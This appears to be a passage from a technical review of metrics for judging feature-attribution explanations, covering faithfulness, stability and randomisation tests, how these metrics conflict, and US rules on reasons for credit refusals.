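For tables, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, add noise to features instead of deleting them. Their two metrics, the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU), share a formula:

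$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

For PGI, $x'$ is the input with a little Gaussian noise added to its $k$ top-ranked features. For PGU, the noise is added to the other features instead. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. With $f = 2a + b$, $k = 1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an explanation that ranks $a$ first has a PGI of 0.16 and a PGU of 0.08. One that ranks $b$ first has a PGI of 0.08 and a PGU of 0.16. Agarwal and colleagues summarise the scores over all values of $k$, but *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes that other researchers use a single set of features, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

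Both prediction gaps, PGI and PGU, depend only on the ranking of the features, so two explanations that rank the features identically by size but give bankruptcy opposite signs get the same scores. These metrics could not have settled the loan conflict, but infidelity could have distinguished the two explanations.

The score also depends on the amount of noise. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 1 whenever $X_1$ is above 0 and never uses $X_2$. At the point $(2, 2)$, noise in $X_2$ cannot change the prediction, and noise in $X_1$ changes it only by pushing $X_1$ below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that happens about three times in 100,000, so the right and wrong explanations will usually tie at 0. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16 per cent of the time. Rawal and colleagues object that tuning the noise requires knowing in advance which explanation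 to expect. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, also warn that faithfulness results on tabular data often change with the settings of the test.

Rawal and colleagues' metric, AXE, avoids adding noise. It measures how well a nearest-neighbour predictor can reproduce the model's predictions from the top-ranked features alone. However, it cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from an exact copy that the model does not use, such as a second column recording the same income.

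### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

Infidelity, comprehensiveness and the prediction gaps all require running the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may then change because of this mismatch, rather than because the removed features were important.

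*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with larger shares.

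The new network has trained on images with missing pixels, so unfamiliarity with such images no longer explains a drop in accuracy. A large drop means the method found pixels whose information the remaining pixels could not replace. The 2018 experiments used five trained networks for each method and share of pixels removed, to average out the randomness of training.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* applied ROAR to small photographs from CIFAR-10. When pixels were selected for removal using Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. The paper used only this dataset because so much retraining takes a lot of computation.

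The greater drawback is that ROAR no longer tests the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that the scores come from retrained models, so they indicate which features matter in the dataset. In the example of the two income columns, the correct explanation identifies the column the model uses. If that column were removed, a retrained model would use the other and be just as accurate, so ROAR would score the correct explanation as worthless. Accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. ROAR can help a researcher choose between explanation methods, but it is poor evidence about one lender's model or one applicant's refusal.

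### Stability

The simplest stability test is to run the method again on the same input. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF, a toolkit for evaluating methods such as LIME and SHAP, which includes a test of this kind. For two runs that select the feature sets $A$ and $B$, it computes

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and averages this over all pairs of runs. Two lists of four features that share three score 3/5.

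The LEAF experiments generated 50 explanations for each of 100 cases, for several datasets and six kinds of model. On a dataset with ten features, SHAP always selected the same ones. With up to 11 features, its software can by default evaluate every possible subset, so it did not need to sample. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, its selections varied, and the paper concludes that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. The test compares only which features are selected, not their signs or order. Reruns with the same background records would also miss the variation that Hwang and colleagues found by redrawing those records.

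Other metrics measure the effect of a small change in the input. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(y) - \phi(x) \rVert$$

Agarwal and colleagues use a relative version, which divides the proportional change in the explanation by the proportional change in the input:

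$$\text{relative input stability} = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \,/\, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert \,/\, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The maximum covers nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and lower scores are better. One variant divides instead by the change in the model's output, and another by the change in its internal representation.

An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score on all stability metrics, whether or not it is correct. For $f = 2a + b$, a method that always returns $(1, 2)$ has a max-sensitivity of 0, but its infidelity in the earlier test is 1. The plain gradient correctly returns $(2, 1)$ for every input, and its max-sensitivity is also 0.

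Stability can still be useful for detecting noise. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, and in most cases this improved both max-sensitivity and infidelity. A stability score can also combine different kinds of instability. For a logistic regression on the German Credit data, Agarwal and colleagues report log relative input stability of −0.01 for the plain gradient, 10.01 for SHAP and 12.84 for random attributions. SHAP draws random samples, and the metric divides any resulting variation by a small change in the input, so SHAP's poor score probably reflects sampling error more than sensitivity to the applicant's data.

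### The credibility index CIES

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a stability score for business users, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). It gives most weight to the top-ranked features. A feature with rank $r_j$ in the original explanation gets a weight $w_j$ proportional to $1/r_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The software then makes $K$ noisy copies $x'_k$ of the input, explains each one, and computes

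$$\text{CIES} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

In the earlier SHAP example, bankruptcy had a value of 0.25 and income 0.15, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If noise typically moves each value by 0.03, CIES is 0.86.

Văduva and colleagues trained four kinds of tree-based model on datasets covering customer departures, credit risk and staff departures. They trained each model with and without SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rarer class. For each combination, they scored SHAP explanations of 100 cases, using 20 copies of each case with 3 per cent noise in the numerical features. Random forests had the highest average CIES at 0.927, followed by CatBoost (0.924), LightGBM (0.863) and XGBoost (0.848). SMOTE sometimes changed the scores substantially. On the staff data, it reduced LightGBM's score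 from 0.936 to 0.700, even though the model's accuracy rose slightly.

These scores depend partly on the model and the data. CIES correlated with the stability of the prediction itself at 0.72 for random forests and 0.33 for LightGBM. A high score may therefore mean only that the noise hardly affected the model. The noise also left categorical features unchanged, which may have raised scores on the credit data, where 13 of the 20 features are categorical.

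Văduva and colleagues developed CIES out of concern that slight noise could change the main reason for a prediction, but the index can miss such a change. If two features have values of 0.25 and 0.24 and noise swaps those values, the top reason changes but CIES is still 0.96. The weighting also seems to matter little for choosing a model, because the average ranking of the four models was the same when every feature had equal weight. Văduva and colleagues claim superior discriminative power because CIES differed significantly from the equal-weight version in all 24 combinations, but the test shows only that the two formulas give different numbers.

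### Randomisation checks

Another kind of test changes the model but keeps the input the same. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that an explanation can help with debugging only if it depends on what the model has learned. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, also described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they trained a network on the same data with shuffled labels. A method fails either test if its maps hardly change.

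According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, was one that failed. For some methods, the numerical comparison detected a difference between maps that looked very similar to a person, so whether a method passes can depend on how one compares the maps. Bordt and colleagues ran the same kind of test on tabular data in their breast-cancer experiment, where SHAP explanations looked much the same after training on random labels.

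*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the images. In an image with only one object, a map may highlight that object whatever the network has learned. Its experiments therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, and it passed the check. According to the paper, these checks give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

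Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. For the model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a method that returned the weights in the wrong order, $(w_2, w_1)$, would pass because its output changes whenever the weights do. For $f = 2a + b$, it would return $(1, 2)$, which has an infidelity of 1.

### What the toolkits measure

LEAF also measures three other properties of a linear explanation, including local fidelity and local concordance. Local fidelity is how well the linear stand-in reproduces the model's classifications at random points near the input. The LEAF paper acknowledges that this measure favours LIME, which fits its stand-in to such points. Local concordance is 1 minus the gap between the stand-in's output and the model's at the input itself, when the stand-in uses only the features shown to the user. In one example, the model's output was 0.72, but the four features that SHAP displayed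 brought the total only to 0.67, for a score of about 0.95. SHAP guarantees that the total matches the model's output only when all the features are shown.

LEAF's third measure, prescriptivity, tests how well an explanation works as advice. The software finds the nearest input at which the stand-in gives a borderline prediction of 0.5, then checks what the model predicts there. For a fictional patient, changing three features reduced the predicted heart risk from 0.81 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 the explanation implied. This patient was chosen as an example because of the high score. On a dataset about drug use, both LIME and SHAP explanations of neural networks had poor prescriptivity. This fits the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that attributions are often a poor guide to what will happen if a feature changes.

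Quantus is a broader library, in which Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in six categories. Besides faithfulness, stability and randomisation, the metrics cover complexity (how few features an explanation uses), formal properties such as whether the scores add up to the right total, and localisation. Localisation metrics test whether the high scores fall within a part of the image that someone has marked as relevant. They measure plausibility unless the evaluator already knows that the model uses that part.

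OpenXAI includes datasets, trained models and public leaderboards as well as metrics. Its first release had eleven metrics, eight for faithfulness and three for stability, and applied them to six explanation methods. It also compares the scores for different groups, such as men and women, to check whether some groups get worse explanations than others.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Six of OpenXAI's faithfulness metrics compare an explanation with a ground truth, which for a logistic regression is the model's coefficients. These metrics are the agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues, with the ground truth replacing the second explanation. On a credit dataset with 23 features, the rank correlation with the coefficients was 1.00 for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, 0.95 for LIME and 0.29 for SHAP.

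The plain gradient was almost bound to score 1.00, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. A SHAP value also depends on how far the applicant is from the average, so the ranking of features differs from one applicant to the next. Rawal and colleagues dispute that coefficients are the right answer for an individual case. Integrated Gradients also scored 1.00, which suggests that the benchmark left out the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. On the same data, PGI gave the plain gradient 0.076 and SHAP 0.045, but this was not an independent check, because tests that add noise also favour slopes, as Han and colleagues found.

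OpenXAI also generates artificial data in which only certain features determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues make the features independent within well-separated clusters to keep a trained model from relying on correlated features instead. They prove that the most accurate model then uses the intended features. A trained network only approximates that model, so the guarantee does not fully cover it.

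*XAI-Units* (2025) tests explanation methods on models with known formulas and calculates the correct attributions relative to a baseline. For $2a + b$ at $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the correct attributions are $(6, 1)$, while the coefficients are $(2, 1)$. An explanation that gives $(6, 1)$ would therefore be right in this benchmark but wrong in one that uses the coefficients as the correct answer.

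The 2026 benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compares nine methods on three kinds of data. Its table has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A neural network learned to predict whether

$$0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2} + 0.25\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2} + 0.125\sin\tfrac{\pi x_3}{2} > 0.6$$

The true importance of a feature is the change in the network's output when the feature decreases by one step. The images are silhouettes of artificial birds. The true importance of a part, such as a wing, is the effect of removing it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removal does not create unfamiliar inputs. This design achieves ROAR's aim without replacing the model, but it requires control over the training data. For the time series, the researchers traced each bird's outline and recorded its distance from the centre.

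They scored the explanations by similarity, the overlap between the true and estimated shares of importance, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Table | Bird silhouettes | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 | not tested |
| LORE | 0.784 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 | not tested |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 0.380 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 | 0.007 |
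| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 | 0.442 |
| RISE | not tested | 0.343 | 0.522 |
| T-SHAP, window version | not tested | not tested | 0.424 |

LORE derives importance from a local set of rules, RISE hides random parts of the input, and T-SHAP adapts SHAP to time series. The ninth method is another version of T-SHAP, which scored 0.386.

The plain gradient's score of 0.980 on the table follows almost directly from defining a feature's true importance as the effect of decreasing it very slightly, since that effect is nearly proportional to the slope. If the researchers had defined importance as the effect of setting a feature to zero, occlusion with a zero baseline would have matched it exactly. KernelSHAP could have estimated Shapley values accurately and still scored 0.601.

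The image results are more informative, because the truth there does not simply reproduce the formula of one of the methods tested. None of the six methods came close to a perfect match. The differences between the top three mean little, because their scores had standard deviations of about 0.43 across images. KernelSHAP scored 0.007 on the time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this may be because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature and used a very small background set.

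They interpret the change in the methods' ranking as support for the "no free lunch" theorem, and conclude that the quality of an explanation depends heavily on the type of data. Their experiment cannot isolate the effect of data type, because the model and the size of the alteration also changed between the table and the images. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark limited to tables, also found that no method was best under all conditions. It recommends that automated modelling software let users choose the explanation method and show them how faithful each one was in tests.

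## When reliability metrics contradict each other

Metrics that score one explanation at a time could settle a conflict between explanations if the metrics agreed. They can conflict too, even on a tiny model with exact arithmetic. Suppose a lender computes an approval score with the formula

$$s = 0.8\max(a, b) + 0.2c$$

where $a$ and $b$ record whether each of two guarantors has signed, and $c$ records whether the applicant has savings. All three inputs are 1, so the score is 1. Removing an input sets it to 0. One explanation names only $a$, and another names only $c$.

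| Metric | Explanation "a" | Explanation "c" | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | "c" |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | "a" |

Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the named input is removed and the others stay in place. Removing the first guarantor doesn't change the score, because the second has also signed. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the named input is left, and the score is 0.8 with one guarantor alone. Both results are correct. An applicant worried that a guarantor will withdraw needs the first row of the table, while a loan officer asking whether one signature is nearly enough for approval needs the second.

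Infidelity can conflict with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes/no features whose score is 20 when all four are present and never rises when one is removed. They compare three attributions, using each attribution's top two features to compute these two metrics.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
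|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first. This matters because, as *XAI-Units* notes, such metrics usually indicate only roughly how a method compares with competing methods.

### Evidence from images, tables and text

Early evidence of such conflicts came from image models. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network.

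One metric replaces pixels one by one, starting with those ranked most important, and averages the drop in the predicted class's probability. Gradient times input scored best when the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP scored best when it was a random colour. A variant starts with the least important pixels, so a smaller drop scores better. This reversed the ranking, with gradient times input last and the edge detector among the two best. The edge detector gives low ranks to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little information.

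Another metric correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of replacing that pixel alone. Across images, the correlation between its scores and those of the most-important-first metric was only 0.00 for SHAP and 0.34 for the plain gradient.

Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. When alpha is low, a metric's average over many images is a poor guide to the best method for the next image. The metric isn't necessarily faulty, because one method may really be better for dogs and another for ships. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and present the study as an illustration of what can go wrong. *Classification Metrics for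 Image Explanations* (2024) adapts the same reliability tests to other image metrics.

Researchers at the bank Capital One looked for similar conflicts on tabular data. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, trained a linear model and a neural network on each of five datasets, including German Credit. For each network they produced explanations with three methods and four references, added random explanations, and repeated everything three times. This gave 39 sets of explanations, which they ranked with three metrics:

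- PGI, the prediction gap on important features.
- Ablation, which alters features in order of importance and measures how fast the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with that of the others.

Barr and colleagues conclude that the metrics show little consensus, but their list of the top three explanations supports a narrower conclusion. PGI and ablation had the same top three, in the same order, on all five datasets, and only the bottleneck distance differed. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that this distance measures an explanation's resemblance to the others, not its faithfulness. It will therefore probably select a poor explanation if most candidates are poor. They also report discrepancies between PGI and ablation over the full rankings, but these matter less to someone who only wants the best method.

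Metrics for explanations written in ordinary language also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two faithfulness tests to explanations of answers to ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The tests gave opposite results in 48 per cent of cases on average, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36 per cent for one language model to 54 per cent for another. Part of the disagreement arises because one test is more lenient. On average, 104 explanations passed only the more lenient test, and 46 passed only the other.

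### How a metric's settings change the ranking

A single metric can also give conflicting results when the analyst changes its settings. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs using the deletion metric, which replaces the most important pixels first and measures how fast the network's output falls. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the pixels.

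The same thing happens with linear models. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 3)$, setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 2 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 3, so $x_2$ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal for linear models when the test replaces features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds noise. Han and colleagues found the same split between amounts and slopes.

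The insertion metric does the reverse, starting with an image whose pixels have all been replaced and restoring the most important ones first. Its rankings were much more stable across 11 kinds of replacement, but 80 per cent of its score came from images unlike real photographs. A method that quickly restores something the network recognises scores well with any replacement, so the stable rankings are weak evidence that the metric is valid.

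None of the common replacements for deleted parts of an image that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted a class when the whole image was filled with the replacement. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement for each network that keeps the features in its second-to-last layer at zero, which improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic.

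PGI depends on $k$, the number of top features the analyst alters. Barr and colleagues used PGI to choose a reference for Integrated Gradients on a spam dataset with 57 features. Examples from the opposite class scored best for $k$ up to 11, a sample of the training data scored best from 12 to 41, and the median scored best above 41. At one value of $k$, random explanations scored better than those that used the median.

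Such sensitivity lets a researcher choose which explanation method ranks best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, collected settings that published studies commonly use. Three step sizes, three kinds of replacement and the choice of whether to rescale the attributions gave them 18 combinations. They compared the absolute value of the plain gradient with KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

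On handwritten digits, the gradient scored 20.2 and LRP 25.2 when noise replaced the pixels (lower is better), but LRP did better, with 19.3 against 23.0, when the pixels were blurred instead. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under some combination of settings, although two of the wins were by only about 2 per cent. If three methods were equally good and the 18 results were independent, a researcher could find a combination that favoured any chosen method more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The real results are not independent, but trying many settings still gives a researcher considerable freedom to find one that favours a particular method.

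Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. With the default settings, the gradient came first on three of the four datasets, but its average rank was the worst on all four. The procedure limits selective reporting, but someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. Averaging can also mix answers to different questions, as it did with the −1 and +2 in the debt example.

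### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers have responded by testing the metrics. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue that a metric can be checked for consistency even though, without true explanations, nobody can establish whether it measures the right thing. Their tool, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. The metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay much the same when the noise is too small to change the predicted class, and the scores should clearly get worse when it is large enough to change the class. MetaQuantus averages four such results into a number between 0 and 1.

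None of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet photographs scored 1. Pixel-flipping, which replaces the most important pixels first, scored 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which scored 0.48, replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attributions.

Most metrics probably can't score 1, because one of the four results is an average p-value, which would be about 0.5 if only chance separated the scores before and after the noise. A metric that was perfect in every other respect would then score about 0.875. The separate results are more informative. Hedström and colleagues ranked three methods, so random rankings would put a method in the same place 33 per cent of the time. After small disturbances, faithfulness correlation did so about 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent for pixel-flipping.

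Another approach is to test the metrics on explanations known to be correct. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. They explained each prediction by listing the pixels the tree checked to reach it, weighted by the impurity criterion used to choose the tree's splits during training. They regard this explanation as perfect, so every metric should give it a perfect score.

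None of the four metrics that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested gave the perfect scores expected. On black backgrounds, faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79 out of a possible 1, and infidelity averaged 6.0 instead of 0. On textured backgrounds, where replacing pixels creates stranger images, faithfulness correlation fell to 0.30 and infidelity rose to about 86 million. They conclude that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

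That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The explanation correctly lists the pixels the tree checked, but its weights measure how useful each split was in training. Infidelity measures how well attributions predict changes in the model's output when the input is perturbed, but these weights were not meant to predict those changes. The sharp deterioration on textured backgrounds is more worrying, because the weights meant the same thing on both sets of images.

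Barr and colleagues avoided the need for a perfect score by taking good explanations of a logistic regression and spoiling them, shuffling a growing share between cases. A faithfulness metric's score should worsen steadily as that share grows, but only ablation's did. The bottleneck distance hardly changed until the share exceeded half, and PGI did not decline steadily.

Even this test is not neutral. The original explanations multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value, so they differed from case to case. PGI adds noise, and in a logistic regression the same features are most sensitive to equal amounts of noise in every case. Another case's explanation may therefore identify them just as well.

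### The three parts of a faithfulness test

The difficulty in both of the last experiments is that a metric can fail a test because it measures something else. Shanklin and colleagues propose a way to make such differences explicit. They write a faithfulness test as

$$\mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

Here $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, which are the altered inputs to set beside the original. The assessment rule $\ell$ defines which response of the model's score $s$ counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing metrics in this form and show that each still ranks explanations as it did before. Five of them are:

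| Metric | Comparison | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the named features | The score falls | Mean of one result |
| Sufficiency | Input with only the named features | The score stays high | Mean of one result |
| Infidelity | Randomly altered inputs | The change matches the attribution's forecast | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Larger falls accompany larger attributions | Correlation |
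| PGI | Noise added to the top features | The score moves in either direction | Mean |

In the guarantor example, comprehensiveness compares the application with a version that lacks the first guarantor, and sufficiency compares it with a version that contains only the first guarantor. An explanation does well on comprehensiveness if the model's score falls a lot, and on sufficiency if it falls only a little.

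Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why metrics disagree:

- **Rival concepts.** People may disagree about what faithfulness is. For example, one person may require an explanation to trace the model's internal computation, while another may require only that removing the named features lowers the score.
- **Different specifications.** People may agree that an explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but differ over what it claims about that behaviour.
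- **Different measurements.** People may agree on the exact quantity but use different procedures to estimate it, each with its own errors.

They argue that differences in how the metrics specify accuracy best explain the disagreement. All eight metrics evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they appear to share one concept of accuracy. But they measure different quantities, so calculating them perfectly would not make them agree.

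Shanklin and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on the eight metrics. An explanation that consists only of the word "guarantor" makes no definite claim, so nobody can judge its accuracy. It could mean that the approval depends on this guarantor, which is false, or that this guarantor alone supports most of the score, which is true. The general requirement of faithfulness does not determine which meaning applies, so they call the requirement incompletely specified and conclude that the choice has to depend on what the explanation is used for.

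The guarantor example is enough to make this last argument convincing. The case against rival concepts is weaker, because the framework includes only metrics that evaluate the model by its outputs, so the eight were bound to share that standard. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. Anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the model's internal computation could reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of metrics they examined.

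Two metrics with different formulas may still be imperfect attempts to estimate the same quantity, in which case some of their disagreement is ordinary measurement error.

### Which disagreements are measurement error

One way to identify measurement error is to keep the claim fixed and improve the measurement. If the disagreement shrinks, at least part of it was error. Better measurement cannot reduce the disagreement in the guarantor example, because every number there is already exact.

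PGI and faithfulness correlation both use random alterations, so too few draws will produce error that more draws can reduce. Faithfulness correlation's rankings were nearly random after tiny disturbances, and this also looks like error, because neither the claim nor the model's prediction had changed noticeably.

Impossible inputs are another source of error. Software often splits a category such as housing into separate yes/no columns, and altering these one at a time can create an applicant who both owns and rents the same home. When Barr and colleagues treated such columns as separate features, the model's performance did not fall steadily as they altered features in order of importance. The decline was closer to steady when they treated each category as one feature.

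When tests disagree because they replace features with different values, they can be measuring different things or measuring the same thing with error, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. If the explanation is that an applicant's debt lowered the score compared with having no debt, then zero debt is part of the explanation, and a test that adds noise measures something else. If the explanation is that a network relied on the dog's ear in a photograph, then grey, blur and noise are three imperfect ways of hiding the ear, and differences between their results are mostly error. Much of the disagreement in the image evidence is probably error of this sort. The incompleteness of faithfulness therefore explains the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency better than it explains why a ranking changes when blur replaces noise.

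### Whether choosing by use invites convenient choices

If the right metric depends on the use, a company could pick the metric that favours its explanation and then describe the use to match. Bordt and colleagues raised the same concern about explanations themselves. Several options may also suit the same use. In lending, for example, Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for choosing the reference but not for deciding how to divide joint effects.

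Shanklin and colleagues propose publishing the specification and its justification. Others can then object if a metric does not test the stated claim. But publication alone would not reveal that someone had tried 18 combinations and reported the best. Fixing the claim and settings in advance would reduce the risk of such selective reporting, as it would for explanations.

Wickstrøm and colleagues note that localisation metrics are harder to manipulate than faithfulness metrics because they have one setting or none, while faithfulness metrics have at least three. But localisation metrics usually measure plausibility, not faithfulness, so they are not a simple substitute.

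Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics, treating none as authoritative, and reporting where they disagree. This makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. In the guarantor example, reporting both scores would also be more informative, because together they show that one guarantor is nearly enough and that either can be spared. Readers can draw that conclusion only if the report explains what each metric tests. A company that published a long list of unexplained scores could still emphasise whichever one suited it.

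## Reasons for refusing credit

United States law sets out what an explanation of a credit refusal has to do, so a test of such explanations can be chosen to match that use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required creditors to give reasons for refusals since Congress amended it in 1976. The duty also applies when a creditor closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the creditor 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them.

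### What a notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a credit score may name only factors in that score, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

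These rules make some disagreements between explanation methods more serious than others. Methods that pick different factors lead to different notices, but methods that pick the same four factors in a different order can lead to the same notice, because the commentary has no rule about order. Opposite signs also matter, since a factor that helped the applicant can't be a reason for refusal. In the bankruptcy case the data scientist recalled, a notice based on one explanation could have listed the bankruptcy, while a notice based on the other would have omitted it. If the lender automatically refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, the commentary requires the lender to name the bankruptcy, and no attribution is necessary.

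The order of the reasons does matter under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that uses a credit score in a refusal must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if one is the number of credit inquiries. The statute's definition, quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), puts these factors in order of importance. Disclosing them does not fulfil the lender's duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), so an applicant may receive two different lists of reasons.

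The commentary does not prescribe any one method for choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. It offers two examples, which both assume that each factor earns the applicant a certain number of points. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark. Alternatively, it can compare the applicant with the average for everyone who applied. Suppose a scorecard has two factors:

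| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 30 | 33 |

The applicant scores 15 points lower on payment history and 10 points lower on credit use than people just above the pass mark, so the main reason for refusal is payment history. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 8 and 13 points, so the main reason is credit use. Both reasons are acceptable under the commentary.

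For a scorecard that only adds up points, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed. The first comparison uses the group just above the pass mark as its reference, and the second uses all applicants. The CFPB therefore already accepts two references that can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, but the commentary does not define that phrase or explain how to apply the examples to a model such as a set of boosted trees. In such a model a factor has no points of its own, because its effect depends on the other factors. A lender that uses one needs an attribution method to work out each factor's share.

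### What has changed since 2022

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told creditors not to use a complex algorithm if doing so would prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In an endnote, the CFPB added that because post-hoc explanations approximate the model, creditors must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

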